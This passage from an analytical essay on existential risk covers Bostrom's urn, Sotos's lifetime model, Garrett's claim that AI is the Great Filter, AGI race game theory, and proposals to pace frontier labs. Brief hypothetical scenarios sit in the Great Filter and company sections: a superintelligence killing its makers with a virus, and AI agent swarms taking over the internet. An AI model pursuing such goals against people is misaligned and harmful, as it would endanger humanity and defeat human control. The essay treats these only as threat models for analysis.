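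The race to build superintelligence fits the second row best. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1 percent chance that an atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. In a footnote, Bostrom applies this to AI, where a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

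This supports the premise about competition, but it also shows how few people would have to change course. If anyone could build a bomb, society would have to deal with every violent person alive. In a race between superpowers, Bostrom thinks it could help greatly if even a few powerful states became more peaceful.

### Surveillance and antidotes

Bostrom considers a complete halt to invention unrealistic, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He thinks the only general protection is to close the gaps in policing and global governance. To show what extreme policing could involve, he describes a world where everyone wears a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers look at the footage and intervene. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world economic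 output. Governments would need to have such a system in place beforehand, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning.

Bostrom offers this as one consideration in favour of surveillance and leaves the overall judgement open, though critics often treat it as his recommendation. He acknowledges that the system could entrench a tyranny. That danger is serious even for someone who cares only about existential risk, since an inescapable dystopia would also be an existential catastrophe. A government able to stop every crime could also stop every attempt to remove it. Limiting surveillance to a dangerous period would avoid this only if people had a dependable way to take the power back.

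A more fundamental objection is that inventions change how dangerous other inventions are. Cheap vaccines and good masks could make an engineered virus much less deadly, and a nuclear explosion would do less harm if people lived far apart. If the urn holds an invention to counteract every black ball, it may be safest to draw quickly and widely, so that we find those inventions sooner.

Drawing more balls at once helps only slightly. Imagine 100 balls in random order, including one black ball and one antidote. If people draw one at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, and count themselves safe when both come out together, the black ball still comes first about 45 percent of the time. Faster research helps more, provided civilisation can survive for a while without the antidote, because it shortens the wait, just as it reduces state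 risk.

Even after an antidote is discovered, it protects people only once it reaches them. Someone has to use the weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine or filter may have to reach billions of people. Faster research does little to shorten the time that distribution takes. Bostrom proposes changing the order of inventions by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This requires some idea of whether a technology will be dangerous or protective before anyone invents it. People can tell that cheap methods of enriching uranium would be dangerous, but they often can't tell where basic science will lead.

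### Trying to count the black balls

Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, consider how to quantify the catastrophic risk from human ingenuity if Bostrom is right about the urn. No black ball has been drawn so far, so any estimate depends heavily on prior assumptions.

*A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Laplace's law of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened in n trials. After n safe draws, the estimated chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). Because each further safe draw lowers this estimate, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1).

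If the coming century produced as many inventions as all of history so far, the chance would be about 50 percent. With a tenth as many, it would be about 9 percent. Counting every patent or only the great inventions gives nearly the same result, as long as the ratio of future to past inventions stays the same.

But Laplace's rule assumes that every proportion of black balls, from none to all, is equally likely. That gives practically no weight to the possibility that there are none, which is the point in dispute. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent chance that the urn has no black balls and applies Laplace's rule to the other 50 percent. After 999 safe draws, the chance of a black ball in the next thousand is about 1 in 2,000, compared with 50 percent under Laplace's rule alone.

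The record is also biased, because no one would survive an extinction to record it. It consists mostly of inventions such as ploughs and steam engines, which are weak evidence about engineered viruses or superintelligence. A useful estimate has to start from how a particular technology could cause a catastrophe.

### A million people with a one-in-a-billion chance

The physician John Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, does this for technologies that many people can use. In his model, E is the number of actors who control a means of ending civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them triggers it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The actors behave independently, and the first use always succeeds. The chance that civilisation lasts y years is then:

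C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

When P is small, the hazard rate is E × P, and half of all civilisations would have ended after about 0.7/(E × P) years (0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded). If a million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance a year of ending their civilisation, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and the median lifetime is about 700 years.

Sotos puts E at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. Two leaders who each had a 1-in-2,000 chance of ending civilisation in a year would be as dangerous as the million. He gets to a million by imagining that 200,000 hospitals employ people who engineer viruses for individual cancer patients. As a rough measure of existing skill, he counted scientific papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015 and found about 1.56 million distinct author names, roughly 180,000 of them on five or more papers.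 None of those people is known to have a means of ending civilisation. E would reach a million only if someone discovered a method that that many people could use, so the model describes what would follow from a black ball but doesn't show that one exists.

The table shows how the result changes. It adds a term for the share of attempts that safeguards stop, which Sotos includes in E.

| | Actors | Chance per actor per year | Attempts stopped | Hazard rate per year | Median lifetime |
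|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | None | 0.1% | 700 years |
| Ten times the access | 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | None | 1% | 70 years |
| Strict licensing | 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | None | 0.001% | 70,000 years |
| Half the motive | 1 million | 1 in 2 billion | None | 0.05% | 1,400 years |
| Strong defence | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 0.001% | 70,000 years |
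| Strong defence, a thousand times the access | 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 1% | 70 years |

Restricting materials or knowledge lowers the number of actors. Screening staff and designing equipment to fail safely lower the chance that each actor causes a catastrophe. Vaccines and other defences stop attempts that people make. Because these factors multiply, reducing any one of them a hundredfold lengthens a civilisation's median lifetime a hundredfold, and a hundredfold increase in access cancels that gain.

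Access may also keep growing. If the number of actors in the starting case rises by 2 percent a year, the median lifetime falls from 700 years to about 135, and at 10 percent a year it falls to about 43. AI could speed up this growth by giving unskilled people expert help, an effect researchers can partly measure in controlled tests.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. If the million actors in Sotos's model included one such person, with a one-in-ten chance of acting each year, a civilisation's median lifetime would be about six and a half years. People who acquire advanced biological skills may be less violent than average, and employers can screen them, but the lifetime depends far more on the few most dangerous people than on everyone else.

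Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many of them a new technology would require. Suppose 10,000 people are willing, and the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 10,000. Cutting the willing to 5,000 helps only if the technology needs more than 5,000 people, and the probability of that is about 7.5 percent. In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving the motive doubles the median lifetime of a civilisation, because a single success is always enough and the only uncertainty is when it comes.

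Sotos expects defences to struggle because defenders would have to detect an attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease takes hold. New attacks could also keep appearing. If a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, civilisation could be exposed for a million years. But that figure assumes that defenders always work on one attack at a time and that no defence covers several. Sotos also calls it a truism that defensive technology generally lags behind offensive technology, but this is the claim in dispute, so his model cannot serve as evidence for it.

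In Sotos's model, a civilisation ends when it loses the ability to communicate across space. This could follow from the collapse of industry and need not mean that everyone dies. Sotos says other end points could be substituted, but E would then have to include only the actors able to cause them. Far fewer people are likely to be able to kill everyone than to wreck an industrial economy.

### When extra effort favours attack, then defence

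The share of attacks that defenders stop depends on how much each side invests. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the effects of AI on international security, examined what happens when both sides increase their investment together. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, they found that growing investment favours attack while investment is low and defence once it is high enough. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

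Software flaws show how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and the defender search equally hard but independently, and the defender repairs every flaw they find. If each side finds 5 percent of the flaws, the attacker has about five that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds half, then falls to about five at 95 percent and about one at 99 percent. The defender eventually wins because the program has a limited number of flaws, and repairing one removes it for good.

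As with a hazard that rises before it falls, nobody could predict the second half of this process from the first half alone. The reversal also depends on the defender repairing the flaws it finds. If users don't install updates, flaws that the defender found long ago stay open to attack. In the example, a single remaining flaw could still be enough for one disastrous attack, so a catastrophe remains possible even when defenders have the advantage.

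Biology may not allow the same reversal. Sotos calculates that changing two letters of the influenza A virus's genetic code can produce about 880 million variants, and changing three about 12 trillion. Only a small fraction would behave differently, but defenders could never develop a separate vaccine against each one. Masks and air filters work against many variants at once, so defenders would do better to invest in them than to try to counter variants one at a time.

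The comparison is harder still when the attacker is an AI system pursuing its own goals. Better AI can help find faults in AI systems and defend computers, but the defenders may rely on the same system that is attacking them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models have two separate sides, each controlling its own investment.

### AI and the silence of the Galaxy

Some astronomers look beyond Earth for evidence of how long civilisations last. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, explains why this seems to be a paradox. Nobody has found a sign of another technological species, yet the Galaxy's rocky planets are about seven billion years old on average. If life is common and usually takes as long to develop technology as it did here, the average technological species should have a head start on us of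 about 2.5 billion years.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation spreading through space must be extremely hard to pass. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. It may lie in humanity's past, for instance in the origin of life, or in its future.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues that AI could be this filter. He expects civilisations to develop superintelligence within decades of starting to use AI widely, but to need many decades or centuries to build self-sustaining settlements on other planets. Until then, a single disaster can end them. Competing groups might turn AI into weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance and release a deadly virus. Garrett concludes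 that a civilisation typically communicates by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

He compares this with the results of searches for alien signals by using the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the Galaxy are sending radio signals at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which new civilisations appear by L, the average number of years for which they transmit. Garrett puts the astronomical terms, which cover the formation of stars and of suitable planets, at about 0.1 a year. For the share of those planets that go on to develop life, intelligence and technology, he takes 0.1, a value he calls highly optimistic. This gives:

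N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

If L is between 100 and 200 years, N is between one and two. Humanity would then probably be alone or nearly alone at any given moment, which fits our failure to detect anyone else.

The fit is weak evidence, because much longer lifetimes fit too. Crawford points out that even with 1,000 civilisations in the Galaxy today, the nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, and present searches might well miss it. In Garrett's formula, 1,000 civilisations correspond to a lifetime of 100,000 years. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower for the terms concerning life. If those terms came to one in a million instead of one in ten, the formula would give only one civilisation in the Galaxy even if civilisations lasted ten million years.

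Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, find that if intelligent life is common, the lack of contact limits civilisations' lifetimes to about 5,000 years in their most optimistic scenario. They stress that this figure, 25 times Garrett's highest, is an upper bound rather than a prediction. Garrett's estimate of 100 to 200 years comes from his assumptions about how quickly AI and space travel develop, and the lack of contact contributes almost nothing to it.

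### Whether the filter could be AI

Garrett describes a race between AI and the settlement of other planets. It is hard to dispute that AI is developing faster than space travel, but this does not show that it is outpacing more direct safeguards, such as alignment and regulation. Garrett argues that regulation will lag and may be impossible, yet he also calls for it urgently, so he does not treat the outcome as fixed.

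Thorstad's doubt that colonists on Mars could stop a hostile AI applies here too. Distance would protect a colony from a virus released on the home planet, so Sotos treats each settled planet as a separate civilisation. But Garrett describes machine civilisations as especially well suited to space travel, and a superintelligence that could spread through the Galaxy could presumably follow its makers to the next planet.

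If AI destroys its makers and survives, the silence becomes harder to explain, because we should then be able to see the AI or it should have reached us. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that probes travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of its age. Accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to that speed would take only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy. Ivliev therefore places the filter slightly later than Garrett does, before a civilisation has AI-run industry in space that can maintain and extend itself. He agrees that AI may destroy civilisations before they get that far.

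*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) contains the related argument that a filter cannot explain the Fermi paradox if it strikes only after a civilisation has built self-replicating probes, because the probes would carry on without their makers. For AI to be the filter, it would have to destroy its makers and then itself, or stop before it spreads to other stars. A nuclear war started by automated weapons could have that result. But most extinction arguments involve a superintelligence that kills people to pursue its own goals, and it would have strong reason to keep going.

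According to Ivliev, the astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI advisers could talk civilisations out of expanding across the Galaxy if their main motive was prestige. Ivliev replies that some civilisations would still want backups of their life and knowledge, and that a single old civilisation that did expand could fill a large region with probes. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling birth rates as the filter and suggests that there are no machine colonists because machines never become conscious. But a machine would not obviously need consciousness to build and launch probes.

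Garrett's filter would also have to stop a very large number of civilisations. With his optimistic values, a new civilisation appears in the Galaxy about once a century, or roughly 100 million over ten billion years. If AI destroyed 90 percent of them, 10 million would survive. Even if it destroyed all but one in a million, 100 would survive, and each could have had billions of years to spread. Crawford's similar calculation, with more generous values, gives ten billion civilisations, a total that doesn't depend on how long each one lasted. There is no sign that any of them ever took over Earth.

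So AI could have a 90 percent chance of killing off any civilisation that builds it and still not explain the silence. Sotos's explanation of the paradox has the same problem. In his model, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ survives 80 times the median lifetime, but this holds only if all civilisations face the same constant hazard. If 1 percent of them found a way to reduce their hazard to almost nothing, about 1 percent would survive indefinitely.

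Crawford sees two possibilities, that advanced species are deliberately hiding from us or that there have never been many of them. He doubts that many independent species would all follow the same rule about hiding, so he concludes that the optimistic values in the Drake equation are probably wrong, most likely because one or more of the biological steps is very improbable.

In *SETI's blind spot* (2026), Garrett offers another explanation, that civilisations quickly move on to technologies our instruments cannot detect. He assumes we can detect a civilisation while its technological level grows a millionfold, which takes about 20 doublings. The civilisation is then detectable for about 500 years if each doubling takes 25 years, about 100 years if each takes five, and 20 years or less if each takes under a year. A short radio lifetime could therefore result from rapid progress rather than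 extinction.

This explains missing radio signals better than missing visitors. Garrett acknowledges that beacons and huge structures might outlast a civilisation, and *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) also notes that technology can remain detectable long after its makers have gone. Crawford therefore wants to look for old artefacts in the Solar System, including microscopic specks of unusual alloys that may have drifted here from other stars. Unlike radio telescopes, such a search could find traces of civilisations that ended billions of years ago.

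Life may simply be rare. According to Ivliev's summary, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that the uncertainty about how life originates and develops is large enough to dissolve the Fermi paradox. Putting a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation hides this uncertainty. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that life arises easily and the Galaxy has 200 other civilisations, and a 50 percent chance that it arises so rarely that there are none. The average is 100, which makes the silence look surprising, even though the chance of there being no other civilisations is 50 percent.

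The silence from other civilisations should still make people somewhat more worried about the future, because we would expect silence if civilisations nearly always destroyed themselves. But we cannot tell from it whether the cause would be AI, nuclear war or engineered disease. And if hardly any other civilisations have ever existed, hardly any have had the chance to build AI, so the silence is no evidence of what happens to those that do.

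## Races to build AGI and the pace of safety research

The danger from AI depends heavily on what a few companies and governments build, how fast they build it and how much they spend on making it safe. According to the premise about competition, rivalry forces these choices on them. A. Nobody, who holds that the most reckless company wins, describes how each step seems reasonable to whoever takes it. Managers drop one restriction to keep up with a competitor, give the system more autonomy because that makes it perform 20 percent better, and eventually let it direct its own improvement.

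The essay also claims that governments could not police this, because anyone with enough computing power could build AGI in a basement. *The Competitive Engines of AGI-Induced Extinction*, a chapter of the later book, concedes that developing AGI now takes enormous resources, but predicts that independent groups will be able to afford it as costs fall. Until then, only a few companies and states would have to agree to hold back.

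The chapter calls the race "a textbook case of game theory", in which everyone pursues their own interest and the result is disaster. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It covers many games, and in some of them selfish players hold back, so the outcome of the AI race depends heavily on which game it resembles.

### When skimping on safety wins

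*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

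A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows who is ahead, so each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes its own AI more likely to fail, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at:

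s = μ/(e × n)

If this level is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, all the teams settle at this level, because none can do better by changing its own safety while the others keep theirs.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster these formulas give when μ is 2, meaning that the largest possible gap in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

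| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, disaster becomes more likely with more teams or more enmity between them. It also becomes more likely when teams know each other's capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. At full enmity, which is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has less reason to cut corners on safety.

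Adding teams occasionally lowers the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the less capable teams take the risks, and the winner among five is rarely one of them. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

A. Nobody's rule corresponds to one extreme of this model. As μ approaches zero, skill hardly matters, every team drops all its precautions, and disaster is certain. At any higher value of μ, the winner keeps some precautions. The chance of disaster can still be 67 percent, but competition alone doesn't make it nearly certain. The result depends on how much speed a developer gains by being careless, and the value of μ for AI is unknown. It may be large for some precautions and small for others. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but some research on making AI follow instructions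 also makes it more useful.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by sharing discoveries or merging, and that funders could favour approaches to AI in which carelessness brings little advantage. The teams in the model cannot do any of this because they each choose once, at the same time, without bargaining.

### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation for why a company would build something that it expects to do more harm than good. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" if it gets there. When the same total resources are split among more firms, every firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to doom.

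They find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, yet all the firms keep racing. With fewer firms, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

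A simplified game with invented numbers shows how this works. Two firms can each race or hold back. The firm that builds safe AGI gains 10 and the other gains nothing, but both lose 20 if doom occurs. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the expected result for one firm.

| | 25% chance of doom | 40% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +2.5 | −2 |
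| Both race | −1.25 | −5 |
| It holds back while the other races | −5 | −8 |

If the chance of doom is 25 percent, each firm does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is what A. Nobody has in mind. If the chance is 40 percent, a firm still races if its rival does, since a payoff of −5 is better than −8. But if it were sure that its rival would hold back, it would hold back too, since a payoff of 0 is better than −2. This change happens when the chance of doom passes one in three. Above that level, both firms will hold back without any threat of punishment, as long as each is confident that the other will.

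A firm that trusts itself more than its rival is harder to restrain. If it puts the chance of doom at 10 percent if it builds AGI and 40 percent if its rival does, being the only one to race has a value of 7 for it. Every developer may believe it is safer than its rivals, but not all of them can be right.

Doom deters firms so little in this game because, when a rival is racing anyway, a firm faces the same expected loss from doom whether or not it joins. Joining gains it half the expected value of safe AGI, and raising the harm assigned to doom from 20 to a million would not change that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the decision of when to deploy AGI and also finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. RAND, an American policy research organisation, built a model that compares the perceived benefits of being first with dangers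 that include uncontrolled AGI and war between great powers. Its results also suggest that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

This cancellation works only if the danger doesn't depend on how many firms take part. If a second firm's entry makes both firms hurry, the entrant adds to its own risk. Suppose that a lone racer in the invented game brings a 25 percent chance of doom. A second firm would do better to stay out if its entry raised that chance above 40 percent. A small company joining a crowded field can reasonably believe that its entry doesn't change the risk, but one of two or three leaders can't.

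Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider several ways to change the outcome. If a firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This contradicts A. Nobody's assumption that one company's restraint only encourages the others to race. Mergers would reduce the number of racers, and a cautious public project could also make private firms more careful.

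In the model, extra resources, such as computing power, always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, giving firms more resources can make AGI safer, especially when there are few firms, because they can then pursue safety as well as speed. In such a market, a tax on computing power meant to reduce the danger could therefore increase it.

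### What a slowdown is supposed to buy

All of these models assume that a developer can make AI safer by spending money or time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how a race makes that time less useful. Safety research extends the range of AI systems that people can handle safely, while capability research pushes the most advanced systems towards and past the limit of that range. Much safety research consists of tests for when a system is about to pass the limit, and these are of little use to a developer who will not stop when they show that it is close. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

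In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. A few days later, forecasters responded with four options for US regulation, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

The simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies could use their computing power only to serve outside customers. A second would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the results of that research, so that none could gain an advantage by passing off capability research as safety work. A third would allow companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Under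 the last, outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would enforce a limit of, say, 1 percent existential risk a month.

The AI Futures Project prefers this last option if it is done well, because it rewards a company for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. But it depends on subjective estimates. Companies would press the assessors to lower them, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The limit is also far looser than those in other industries. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

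### How much safety a month of research produces

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned these proposals into a model of one AI laboratory. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the laboratory uses half its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

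The monthly hazard rate, λ, is:

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk of the current model, k is the transition risk for each unit of capability gained, and v is the speed at which capability advances. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger from the current model and all later ones, so early research keeps protecting people.

At full speed, the hazard rate rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month. If the final rate held for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70 percent. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months, because the AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. A warning system based on the danger in the first year would therefore be badly misleading.

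Gan supposes that a regulator makes two promises. The hazard will never exceed a ceiling of about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, and no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, since a foreign rival could otherwise catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both follows from a short calculation:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a state risk 57 times the ceiling. Research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
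2. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. That is 20 times the usual share, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so knowledge grows only 2.7 times as fast.
3. Reaching the ceiling therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 at full speed and the 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

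This is a minimum, because a laboratory that spent all its computing power on safety would never finish the AI. Under Gan's workable policy, the laboratory does only safety research for a year before developing the AI. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the full-speed path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half and spend the rest on safety. The laboratory keeps both promises as long as research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

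At that level of productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, seven and a half months of learning are enough, and customers lose only 4.1 percent.

Gan's calculation assumes a full-speed risk of 75 percent. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which described itself as "highly uncertain" and offered the number only as an example. Gan also repeats the calculation with risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent. The required productivity stays the same because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk.

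The 2.9-month figure also rests on a guess. In its example, the AI Futures Project supposed that good regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause and worked backwards to calculate that a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. If the example had used 60 percent instead of 40, the same method and ceiling would give a minimum of about 32 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises.

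Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because the catastrophe has not happened and no one can count how many times research prevented it. Researchers can count papers, staff and computing power, but these counts don't measure how much less likely a disaster has become. If productivity could be close to zero, no regulator can guarantee any low ceiling. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that current models help safety researchers achieve much more than they could before. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but points out that a regulator can't base a guarantee on it.

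It is therefore uncertain whether safety research advances more slowly than capabilities. Supporters of this claim can show that companies spend much less on safety, but depending on how hard the problem is, a small effort might be enough or even an enormous one might fail.

A developer that spends more on safety need not lose its technical lead. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the laboratory takes the extra computing power from customers rather than from capability research, so every advance arrives on its original date. If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger was lower to begin with. The developer would still lose sales, though, and might fall behind later if it needs that revenue to pay for its next computers. In 2023 OpenAI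 pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on aligning superintelligence, four times the share in Gan's full-speed scenario.

### The rival abroad

Gan's model assumes that the laboratory always obeys the rules, and it represents the foreign rival only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) instead models the rival as a second country that is six months behind and does its own research. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. In this scenario, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about China, whose companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker methods to steal if the United States slowed down. A country that slows down therefore also slows its pursuer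 to some extent, which A. Nobody's argument leaves out.

The advantage lasts only about a year, however, and a country cannot regain it once it is used up. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable late, when the danger is greatest and AI can help with safety research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* likewise finds that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though it warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good. But a late slowdown lets a rival catch up just when AI is most dangerous. In Gan's scenario with a racing follower, a monthly risk ceiling makes the leader's own AI safer but raises the risk to the world. A safety rule that works well for one country acting alone might therefore be worse than no rule when a rival is racing.

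Both countries do better if both pause, but each would have to watch for secret work by the other. Gan finds that an agreement to pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Both countries could still end up racing under the same conditions, as in the invented game with a 40 percent chance of doom, so the outcome can depend on what each expects the other to do.

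The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time because computers keep improving during the pause, so a country that cheats later can reach the frontier faster. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, leaving its rival less time to find out and respond. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation can last 18.9 months. It can last 25.5 months if both countries carry out verified safety research during the pause, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin.

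Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That is much longer than any of these periods, so the two countries would have to combine several improvements or limit the growth of computing power. Gan's figures depend on assumptions about national interests and on the same guesses about risk, and they do not forecast how long a real treaty would last. Rival states have tried to limit other dangerous technologies, with mixed results.

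### What the companies said and did

These models can be compared with what happened when the heads of leading AI companies publicly said they wanted to slow down. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests. He contrasted the "lightning pace" of AI with the slowness of legislation. This gap is an example of Ogburn's cultural lag, and Amodei is helping to cause it.

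Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry after working at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right."

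Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei proposed independent safety evaluations, common standards and global coordination (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Urges AI Industry To Slow Down*, 2026). Gan notes his estimate that slower progress could give safety research another year or two.

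The 2025 essay considers whether a small group of rich and powerful people might recognise the danger, and calls this "possible but unreliable" because someone else would carry on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a less fatalistic explanation. A firm may sincerely want rules that bind everyone, because they would relieve it of the pressure to cut corners, and still race until those rules exist. If so, the three statements are evidence that the companies would accept a joint slowdown, but not that any of them would slow down alone.

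A slowdown that the companies arranged among themselves might conflict with antitrust law, which is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less because such agreements usually hurt customers. But in a race where haste endangers everyone, the public may benefit from less competition. Governments could remove this legal obstacle by making the slowdown compulsory through a law or treaty.

A company's use of its computing power is better evidence of its pace than its chief executive's statements. According to 2026 accounts that Gan cites, at least 73 percent of one frontier laboratory's spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent in the full-speed scenario. This single figure does not show how much went to safety research, or whether the laboratory has slowed down since Amodei's essay. But the AI Futures Project's second option would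 reserve 70 percent of computing power for customers, so such a laboratory would have to more than double their share. If it did this alone, its rivals could continue their capability research.

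## Arguments that superintelligent AI would almost certainly cause extinction

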